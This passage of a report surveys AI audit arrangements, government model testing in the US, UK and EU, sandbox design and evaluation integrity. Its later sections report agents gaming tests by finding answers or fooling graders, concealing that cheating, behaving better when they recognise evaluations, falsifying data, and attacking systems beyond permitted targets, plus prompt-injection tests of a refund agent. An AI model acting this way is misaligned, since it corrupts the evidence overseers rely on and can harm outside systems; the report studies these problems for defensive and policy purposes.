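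OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

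OpenAI's programme disappointed some researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and accepts that the programme may satisfy the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. But he says it falls short of Altman's promise. The scopes of the assessments support his view. Transluce's six weeks are closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2, which takes months at least, and a team that examines one set of tests cannot vouch for the whole company.

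### Audit laws and the case for a standards board

Anthropic and OpenAI invited these evaluators and could presumably stop doing so. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. Signed in July 2026, it is the first US state law with such a requirement, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

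Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. They also want a separate review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of behaviour that can change from day to day. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when those change, for example when the developer replaces the model.

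*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent body to decide what a competent audit involves. The paper distinguishes standards for AI systems, which state what a system must do, from audit standards, which state how auditors should work. The board would revise the audit standards as the technology changed, and would involve developers, auditors, governments and the public.

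They think fixed standards can do harm, because outdated standards give false comfort. Within a year, ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained the ability to handle images. Early safety checks were based on the assumption that a text-only model could not carry out long tasks. In 2023, the program AutoGPT linked several copies of a model to carry out multi-step plans, which none of those checks had covered. Published tests can also leak. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, which can make a score unreliable even if the company never trains on them.

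Manheim and colleagues want auditors to examine how a developer builds and manages its models, including its safety culture. They cite precedents from other industries. US aviation assessors ask employees how they see their company's safety culture, and drug regulators inspect factories regularly and publish the results. Financial auditors see confidential records without making them public.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body with stronger powers, modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

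Such a board might itself settle on rules too early. Continually revising them is a reasonable answer if the board works quickly. Industry could also gain control of the board, a danger that Manheim and colleagues acknowledge in drug regulation. A board for auditing methods also would not decide what rate of successful attacks is acceptable for a model that handles refunds.

Audits can also turn into checklists, as parts of financial auditing have. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods, widen the scope when they find something worrying, and treat an unjustified refusal of access as evidence against the company. This freedom makes audits harder to compare, so the researchers want auditors to record their methods well enough for someone else to repeat the work. For the refund agent's model, that would mean publishing at least the attacker's goal, access, budget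 and counting rule.

### Who pays the auditors, and who they are

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor paid the same fee whatever the result may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

Other professions treat a client as a possible threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. That limit would be hard to meet for an auditor working only for frontier developers, which would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15 percent. Firms with other business could meet it more easily. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other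 than the audited company. For instance, a public body could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors.

Auditors can depend on developers for more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

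METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It reported that the company's evidence on automated research was too weak to support the conclusion, and it disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted in November. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its government examiners after an unwelcome report, but METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. A law like Illinois's helps, though a developer that can choose its auditor may still choose a lenient one.

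Stricter independence rules would also shrink an already small pool of auditors. METR is working inside both companies, and many other experts own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical work under supervision. They would also bring in accounting firms and security testers, who already know how to handle confidential records and break into networks. State evaluators have some of the necessary people too, though governments struggle to hire and keep them. These measures would help most with information security, where the skills already exist, and less with questions such as whether a model is sandbagging, which few people outside the AI companies and a handful of evaluators know how to investigate.

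## Security testing by governments

A government can do three things that a private auditor cannot. Its intelligence agencies know which break-in methods foreign hackers currently use, so they can check whether a new model has learned them. If it tests models from several companies, it can warn one developer about a weakness it found in a rival's model. It can also legally require developers to take part.

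The first two advantages conflict. If a test relies on secret intelligence, testers can show the full results only to people with security clearance, which many of the engineers who could fix the model lack. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have made different choices about secrecy and compulsion. A useful comparison covers who chooses the tests, who sees the results, what happens after a bad result, and whether anyone else can repeat the work.

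### The American order, step by step

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which also created the vulnerability clearinghouse, covers the testing of AI models in Section 3. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", or roughly how good it is at hacking. The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". A model therefore gets this label for its hacking ability, regardless of how easily an email from a stranger could hijack it.

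The next steps are voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure. Separately, the order directs agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

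The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long they may have it before public release. If they had it for another 30 days, the public would wait 60. An earlier draft included a request for up to 90 days of government review, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, but industry representatives objected that this would slow releases.

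The section ends by ruling out its use as a basis for any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A developer can ignore the scheme, or take part, receive alarming results and release the model anyway. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts this reliance on incentives with the rules in the EU and China.

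Developers may still feel some pressure to join voluntary reviews after seeing the administration restrict another company's model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This was probably the export control dispute described in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), when parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Claude Mythos 5. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

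### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. On the day officials briefed the industry, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed that day and spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in August, reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Models under review stay in high-security storage with detailed access logs, and officials from several parts of the administration review them.

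Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The government then tests a model similar to the one customers will use, but the developer has little time to change it before release. Apollo Research's complaint about late outside testing applies here.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This omission is odd because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so testing before release is arguably most useful for these models. Chinese developers would have been very unlikely to send theirs to the NSA, but American developers might have.

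It is also unclear whether or when the testing started. In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models" but named no companies. Defense One noted that his remarks did not show developers had begun providing models through the programme.

The same article cites a New York Times report that the NSA was using a version of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA therefore judges how dangerous these models are and also wants to use them. Using them should make it a better tester, but could also give it a reason to prefer that developers leave a model's hacking skills intact and restrict who can use them.

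### Whether the threshold should stay secret

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's briefing, gives the main objection to a classified threshold. Developers may not know beforehand whether their models will cross it, and the public can't comment on the criteria, though it usually can on a federal standard. The firm adds that foreign developers might face problems in their own countries if they gave a model to an American intelligence agency.

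Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objects that only handing over the model is voluntary, and that the NSA applies the label through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can presumably test as any other customer could. But the agency would have trouble running its benchmark on an unreleased closed model unless the developer cooperated.

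The order partly addresses the first objection by letting developers ask about a particular model. But a yes or no on one model gives developers little help in designing the next, and it doesn't help companies outside the process. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

The case for secrecy is that publishing a test would help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, which is mostly critical, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If the tasks draw on current intelligence, publishing them would expose that intelligence too.

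Publication would also make the test easier to game, as it does for any benchmark. A developer that wanted to avoid review might tune its model to score just below a published threshold, though in a voluntary scheme it can decline.

These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but the government has hidden much more. It could publish the types of task, the number of attempts allowed, the rule for counting a success and the score that triggers the label without revealing any exploits. Developers would then know roughly what they were aiming for. Someone could still tune a model to the published score, so the agencies might have to change the tasks often.

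The case for hiding the framework is even weaker, because the order classifies only the benchmark and a hacker would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts or what a company agrees to when it joins. Yet CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports that federal agencies were by then facing a lawsuit over it.

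### CAISSI's unclassified tests

The US government also has a civilian tester at NIST. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. It became CAISI in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name is consistent with an order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

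NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. CAISSI also looks for backdoors in foreign models and helps industry develop voluntary standards. A less neutral part of its mandate is to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure US dominance of international standards.

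Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

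In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House after reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on leading models. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) supports a strong role for the NSA but argues that open results help other researchers improve their own tests. He also cites the centre's published work on security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which warned businesses considering them.

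Any such instruction did not stop all publication. The centre later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in mid-June. In July it published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of another Chinese model. The study compares models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model given a known vulnerability can develop a complete working exploit. The study names the benchmark and shows 95 percent confidence intervals, so other testers at least know what to try to reproduce.

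A business may therefore find more published government evidence about a Chinese model than about an American one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Companies might share less if the agreements provided for it.

CAISSI is still the American body most likely to produce a test method that others can use. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help a person gets from an AI system, such as help planning a cyberattack. Developers and outside researchers can criticize the draft before it is final, which they cannot do with the NSA's benchmark.

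### The United Kingdom's tests by invitation

UK AISI is part of a government department and is not a regulator. It tests leading models before and after release, but only with the developers' agreement. If a company refused, the institute could not compel it to hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine.

Even so, the institute has had good access, though not always much time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an April article on the NSA's use of Mythos, reports that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to the model through the institute. British intelligence and the institute therefore seem to share a route to the developers. The American arrangement separates classified and unclassified testing more sharply, at least formally.

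UK AISI also tests how well a model's safeguards hold up against skilled attackers, which the American benchmark does not cover. Its jailbreak timings help people decide how far to trust a new model. The institute has released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so outsiders can build similar tests. They cannot repeat its jailbreak tests exactly without the jailbreaks, which would be risky to publish.

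A tester that depends on developers to invite it has some reason to soften its public criticism. The institute does publish unwelcome results, including an account of a July 2026 test in which a model attacked a real software project. Its finding that every system it tested had vulnerabilities is less awkward to publish because it doesn't single out any company. The institute may well be blunter with developers in private, and they decide what to do about its findings.

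### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can compel developers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. These developers must attack their own models, document the results and follow "standardised protocols" that reflect the state of the art.

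The Commission usually starts by asking for documents. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. A warning from its scientific panel could prompt such an investigation. The Commission can demand access to the model through the interface customers use or by other technical means, including access to source code, but must state its legal basis and reasons.

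If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses access, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

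These powers are much stronger than the American or British ones, but there is no agreed test to apply. The Act doesn't specify how many attacks a model should withstand, and the protocols it refers to are not settled. Until there are formal standards, developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that ran a weak test could argue that nobody had defined a strong one, and the Commission would have to prove from the details that the test was inadequate.

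The Act also does not require the Commission to test a model before release, so an evaluation may come after millions of people have started using it. The Commission's July plan to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models suggests it does not yet have all the expertise it needs. Its inquiries into the 2026 test incidents may be an early trial of how far its powers extend.

### What the refund agent's owner would learn

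| Question | NSA benchmark | CAISSI | UK AISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | The NSA, Treasury and CISA | CAISSI, by agreement with the developer | UK AISI, by agreement with the developer | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| Who sees the results? | Officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Officials and the developer, and sometimes the public | Officials and the developer, and sometimes the public | The Commission and the developer, under confidentiality rules |
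| What follows from a bad result? | A label and an invitation to share the model early | The developer decides | The developer decides | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and possibly fines |
| Can outsiders repeat the work? | No | Partly, when it names the benchmark | Partly, with its software but not its jailbreaks | Only if the Commission publishes its method |

Suppose all four tested the model behind the online shop's refund agent. The NSA might label it a covered frontier model, but the order doesn't require the agency to tell the public. The Commission might force the developer to withdraw the model from the European market. The shop would then know that something was wrong, but perhaps not what, and would have to find another model quickly.

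Mandatory testing would help with developers that refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might consider whether to require testing before release, and lists a bill that would do so for certain models. But a legal requirement would not make the results more useful to the shop if they stayed classified or measured only how well the model attacks others.

The January 2025 hijacking test by American and British red-teamers is still the government work that would help the shop most, and it needed neither secret intelligence nor legal powers. None of the three governments is required to repeat it when a developer releases a new model.

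## Isolated test environments and what their results prove

If someone repeated that hijacking test on the live refund agent, a successful attack would send real money to a real account, and a clumsy test might email thousands of customers. Testers therefore usually build a mock shop with invented orders, a mailbox that nobody outside can reach, and a payment tool that records each refund without paying it. Building one safely takes several layers of protection, but it is harder to decide how far a result from the mock shop applies to the real one.

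### The layers of isolation

Several other evaluators use the sandboxes in Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation software. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* lists METR, Apollo Research and CAISI among them.

The model and Inspect both run outside the sandbox. To look up an order, the model writes a request, and Inspect runs the matching command inside the sandbox and passes the output back to the model. Nothing happens inside unless Inspect starts it, so the answers to the test and the password for the model developer's service can stay outside. The weak point is the output, which Inspect has to read. UK AISI is already considering how a future agent might use it to attack Inspect's code.

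Inside, the commands run in a container or a virtual machine. A container is an isolated group of programs that shares the core of the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its own operating system. It takes more resources but is generally harder to break out of. The toolkit offers Docker Compose for simple sets of containers, Kubernetes for larger ones, and Proxmox for virtual machines in high-risk tests.

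UK AISI's guidance sorts isolation into three kinds. Tool isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops it from taking over the computer that runs the test environment, and network isolation controls what it can contact. A tester can set each one separately. The refund agent only searches orders, sends mail and pays refunds, so tool isolation provides most of the protection and an ordinary container is probably enough. A coding agent that can run any program it writes needs much stronger host isolation.

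Isolated test environments usually block all network traffic by default. Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems, blocks all traffic from untrusted code except to a few internal addresses that the platform needs to function. Some tests need more network access, and how much internet access to allow became a serious dispute after several environments failed in 2026.

Credentials need their own rules, because a password that works outside the test environment makes the network block much less useful. The mock shop should have no live payment keys. If a test needs a key, the key should expire quickly and give access to only one resource. Dyff applies the same idea to data by giving each job a read-only copy after checking that the user may see it.

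The logs, kept out of the agent's reach, should record both calls to the model and commands in the sandbox. UK AISI has since published an engineering playbook that includes a layer for auditing model calls. The last layer is shutdown. Time and spending limits end a run that goes on too long or costs too much, and a person or a monitor can end it sooner, cancel the agent's credentials and rebuild the environment from a clean copy. The shop should test the shutdown in advance.

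### Testing the environment itself

One wrong setting can undo a layer of protection without anyone noticing. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 short Python programs that check for such errors. Each attempts something that malicious code might do and records whether the environment allowed it. Nineteen look for information about the system and its files, 17 try to read or change files, eight try to contact the outside world, and seven attempt damage such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down.

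Rabin and colleagues ran the programs on Dyff, which blocked every outside contact and every damaging operation. The programs could still read a list of settings that included keys and internet addresses, so the team reviewed whether the container needed them. On an ordinary research laptop, the programs could contact the outside world by every route they tried and could also shut the machine down. The team says it has seen some researchers run AI-written code on their laptops with few or no protections.

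SandboxEval is good at catching careless configuration, but a clean result doesn't show that an environment could hold a capable agent. Its 51 programs are a fixed set, and a skilled attacker would look for a flaw they don't cover. For the riskiest actions, the team tested a substitute. For example, it inferred whether code could fill the disk by checking whether the code had permission to write to a folder.

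### Mock networks for attack exercises

The mock shop is enough for testing whether strangers can hijack the agent, but testing how well a model attacks other systems takes a more elaborate environment. Evaluators began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a server and find a hidden string of characters. These are easy to mark because the model either submits the right string or doesn't.

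Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains why the institute wanted something better than short puzzle challenges. Most of these challenges use only Linux servers, and every machine can reach every other. They contain few false leads, and hardly any have defenders watching for an intruder. Real attackers spend a lot of time on dull exploration, trying things that go nowhere while avoiding detection, which the challenges leave out.

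A cyber range is a mock network for testing attacks. UK AISI builds its ranges from virtual machines on its own servers, with firewalls between them, several operating systems and working security monitors. Testers can measure whether an attack had its intended effect and whether it set off an alarm. Defenders can also use the records to see what an AI attack looks like from their side. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which he thinks is probably the right priority.

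### What a result allows the shop to claim

Suppose the shop sends 300 malicious emails to the agent in its mock shop and none produces a refund. The shop wants to conclude that the live agent is safe from strangers' emails. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a paper from Fujitsu's European research arm, offers a way to check how much of that conclusion the test supports. It mostly covers robots, cars and industrial plant, but one of its examples is an agent that uses software tools.

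They define a sandbox as the whole experiment around a system, with eight components, written S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). In the mock shop, U is the refund agent and E is its environment of invented customers and orders. B is the boundary, including the blocked network and the fake payment tool. C is whatever the testers can vary, here the emails. M is the monitoring, I is the means of intervening, and A is the record the shop keeps. R is the remaining risk, including the risk from kinds of email the testers did not think to send.

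Singh and colleagues sort sandboxes into five overlapping types:

- simulations, such as a driving simulator
- digital twins, which are virtual copies linked to a real machine or process by its data
- security sandboxes, which include cyber ranges
- regulatory sandboxes, which add official supervision
- agent-based sandboxes, where an agent works with tools, websites or other agents

The mock shop is mainly an agent-based sandbox, and becomes a security sandbox as well once the malicious emails arrive.

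They then list fifteen dimensions for judging the evidence. Five matter most for machines: how faithfully the test reproduces sensor readings and surroundings, timing, networks and the physical response of equipment, and whether it includes the real hardware and software. Five concern how well testers can vary the conditions, record what happens, contain harm, repeat the experiment and move it to other tools. The other five are how well results transfer to live use, how realistic the attacks and faults are, whether testers can run enough trials, whether outsiders can inspect the materials, and whether records of approvals and risks exist.

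For a particular claim, each dimension gets a grade of Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent. A fifth grade, Unclear, counts as Absent when someone wants to rely on the claim. The testers pick out the dimensions that the claim cannot do without, meaning those whose failure would be enough to sink it. If D is the claim, Rel(D) is that list and e(d) is the grade of dimension d, then the claim's grade can be no higher than

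L(D) = min e(d), over every d in Rel(D).

In words, a claim about live use is no stronger than its weakest necessary dimension. A small shop that had run the test on 300 emails might grade itself like this:

| Dimension | Evidence from the mock shop | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Recording what happens | Logs outside the agent's reach cover every email, request and refund | Strong |
| Repeating the test | The shop kept the emails and settings, but the developer may change the rented model | Moderate |
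| Containing the harm | The live permission checks ran, but only against a fake payment account | Moderate |
| Realism of the attacks | Fixed emails, with no attacker who adapts | Weak |
| Transfer to live use | Nobody has compared the mock shop with the real one | Weak |

The lowest grade is Weak, so the claim that the live agent is safe is also Weak. Sending 30,000 of the same emails would greatly reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not change that grade. Hiring attackers who adapt would fix one of the two Weak entries, but the claim would stay Weak until the shop also compared the mock shop with the real one.

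The shop could also make a smaller claim, that none of these 300 emails worked in the mock shop. The logs support this well, and it needs no evidence that the results transfer to the real shop. A more useful claim would be that no email can make the agent refund more than the purchase price or pay anyone but the original customer. This claim would rest on the payment checks in ordinary code. It depends on whether the code checks every payment, has the right order records and leaves the agent no other way to pay, and the shop can test these conditions much more thoroughly than it can test a language model.

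Singh and colleagues' own example, a tool-using agent, does worse than the shop. They consider agents that do well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two sets of tasks with mock websites and tools. The records are good and others can repeat the tests. But they don't show that permission limits would hold on real accounts, so the claim that the agent is safe to use there gets the grade Absent.

The rule is a sensible guard against overclaiming, but it relies too heavily on judgment to count as a measurement. Singh and colleagues graded their own examples, and two laboratories could easily disagree about whether some evidence is Weak or Moderate, or whether a dimension is necessary. A claim with one Weak entry gets the same grade as a claim with five, so the researchers keep the full list of grades beside the minimum. They say that the result is not a probability of safety, and that even Strong grades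 throughout wouldn't prove a claim.

### Unrealistic conditions

The Weak grade for transfer is hard to avoid, because a test environment is always simpler than the setting it imitates. For example, the mock shop's customers don't send angry replies or attach photographs of the wrong lamp unless someone thinks to include those behaviors.

One way around this is to test models on real conversations. In a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation, researchers take recent conversations and replace the old model's reply with one from a new model. They look for bad behaviour in the new replies and estimate how often it will happen after release. They can then check the estimate against what the released model does.

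OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of coding agents. The company replayed 54,218 of its own staff's past tasks with GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, using another language model to simulate the tools so that the agents could not damage anything real. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

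To test how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed a separate AI judge each original run next to its replay and asked which was real. The judge picked the Astra replay 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected if it could not tell them apart. This shows only that this judge often mistook the replay for the real run. Replaying old tasks also cannot show what users will ask of a more capable model once they have it.

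### Agents that cheat

Some test results are wrong because the agent found a way to score without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how CAISI searched its old test records for such cases in 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that spoils the measurement. An agent can do this without intending to deceive.

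The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) divides cheating into two types. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic marking without solving the problem. The confirmed rates were mostly low. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, agents found the answer online in 0.3 percent of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix old software bugs, they copied from a newer version of the software in 0.1 percent of runs and got around the checks in 0.2 percent. The highest rate was 4.8 percent, on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench. Agents there had to exploit a particular vulnerability, but some crashed the server instead, and the marking program accepted that.

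These figures are lower bounds because CAISI counted only successful cheating that its AI reviewer flagged and a person then confirmed. Attempts were much more common. CAISI reports that every model in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer, and none of the guesses worked. The successful cases on CVE-Bench were concentrated in a few tasks where several models had found the same loophole, so task design was at least part of the cause.

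CAISI also discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's instructions were unclear about which was right, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the others had published. Two laboratories could have reported different scores for the same model without ever knowing why. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore asks benchmark writers to state what an agent may use. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in its cyber tests agents can install software and reach a short list of approved sites. But real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate what a model can do.

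Newer models try to cheat fairly often. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model checked in its cyber tests tried to cheat. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. These rates aren't directly comparable with CAISI's figures, which count successful cheating by older models on different tasks. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and UK AISI thinks the details of training matter a good deal.

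Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. The models did not always disclose their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. UK AISI has people read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

Cheating can make a result unusable even when evaluators catch it. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50% success. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

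| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and instead used other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge what Sol could do.

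### Models that recognise a test

Cheating usually inflates a model's apparent capability. A model that recognises a test may instead act more carefully during it, and so look better behaved than it is. Evaluators call this recognition evaluation awareness and mostly detect it by checking the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

In October 2025, Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including one that tempts the model to commit blackmail. Anthropic wrote in its system card, quoted by Willison (2025), that the model often showed that it recognised the tests, so the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour.

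In 2026, Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 percent of samples. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra recognised so often that it was being tested and Apollo had so little time.

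In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, the rate of test recognition was 9.6 percent for Astra and 2.8 percent for Sol. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed signs of recognising a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, which is decent evidence that recognition does not explain the whole improvement. However, this check covers only recognition that the models wrote down, and the same system card reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it.

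OpenAI's best-known result for Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The system card describes a test of this kind, in which a tempting but forbidden system was placed beside the real target. It reports much more reasoning about grading and monitoring in that test than in the replayed tasks. Astra's reasoning of this kind was mostly about whether the task was impossible on purpose, and a model that suspects a trick might stay within bounds for that reason alone.

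Researchers can test the effect more directly by changing the model's internal workings. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned being tested much less and misbehaved more, as you would expect if it had been behaving better because it recognised tests. The speaker says questions about cause and effect remain open, and suppressing such features might also change the model in other ways. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a related experiment on a model trained to behave differently in tests. The researchers could push it towards its test behaviour without a matching rise in remarks about being tested, so a search for such remarks could miss a good deal of test awareness.

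Models can also be wrong about what is a test. In a simulated hacking exercise run by UK AISI, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade it. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, as they were. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in live use. But in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits, so a model's belief that it is in a test offers little reassurance.

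In the open-weight models surveyed by the study of unstated awareness, whether a model recognized a test depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting looked. Improving the mock shop's web pages may therefore help less than giving the refund agent ordinary work. The shop could replay last month's customer emails, with names and card details removed and a malicious line added to some. It already knows how the live agent handled the originals, so the emails without a malicious line would also provide the comparison between the mock shop and the real one that its first test lacked.

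## The 2026 test incidents and the containment rules that followed

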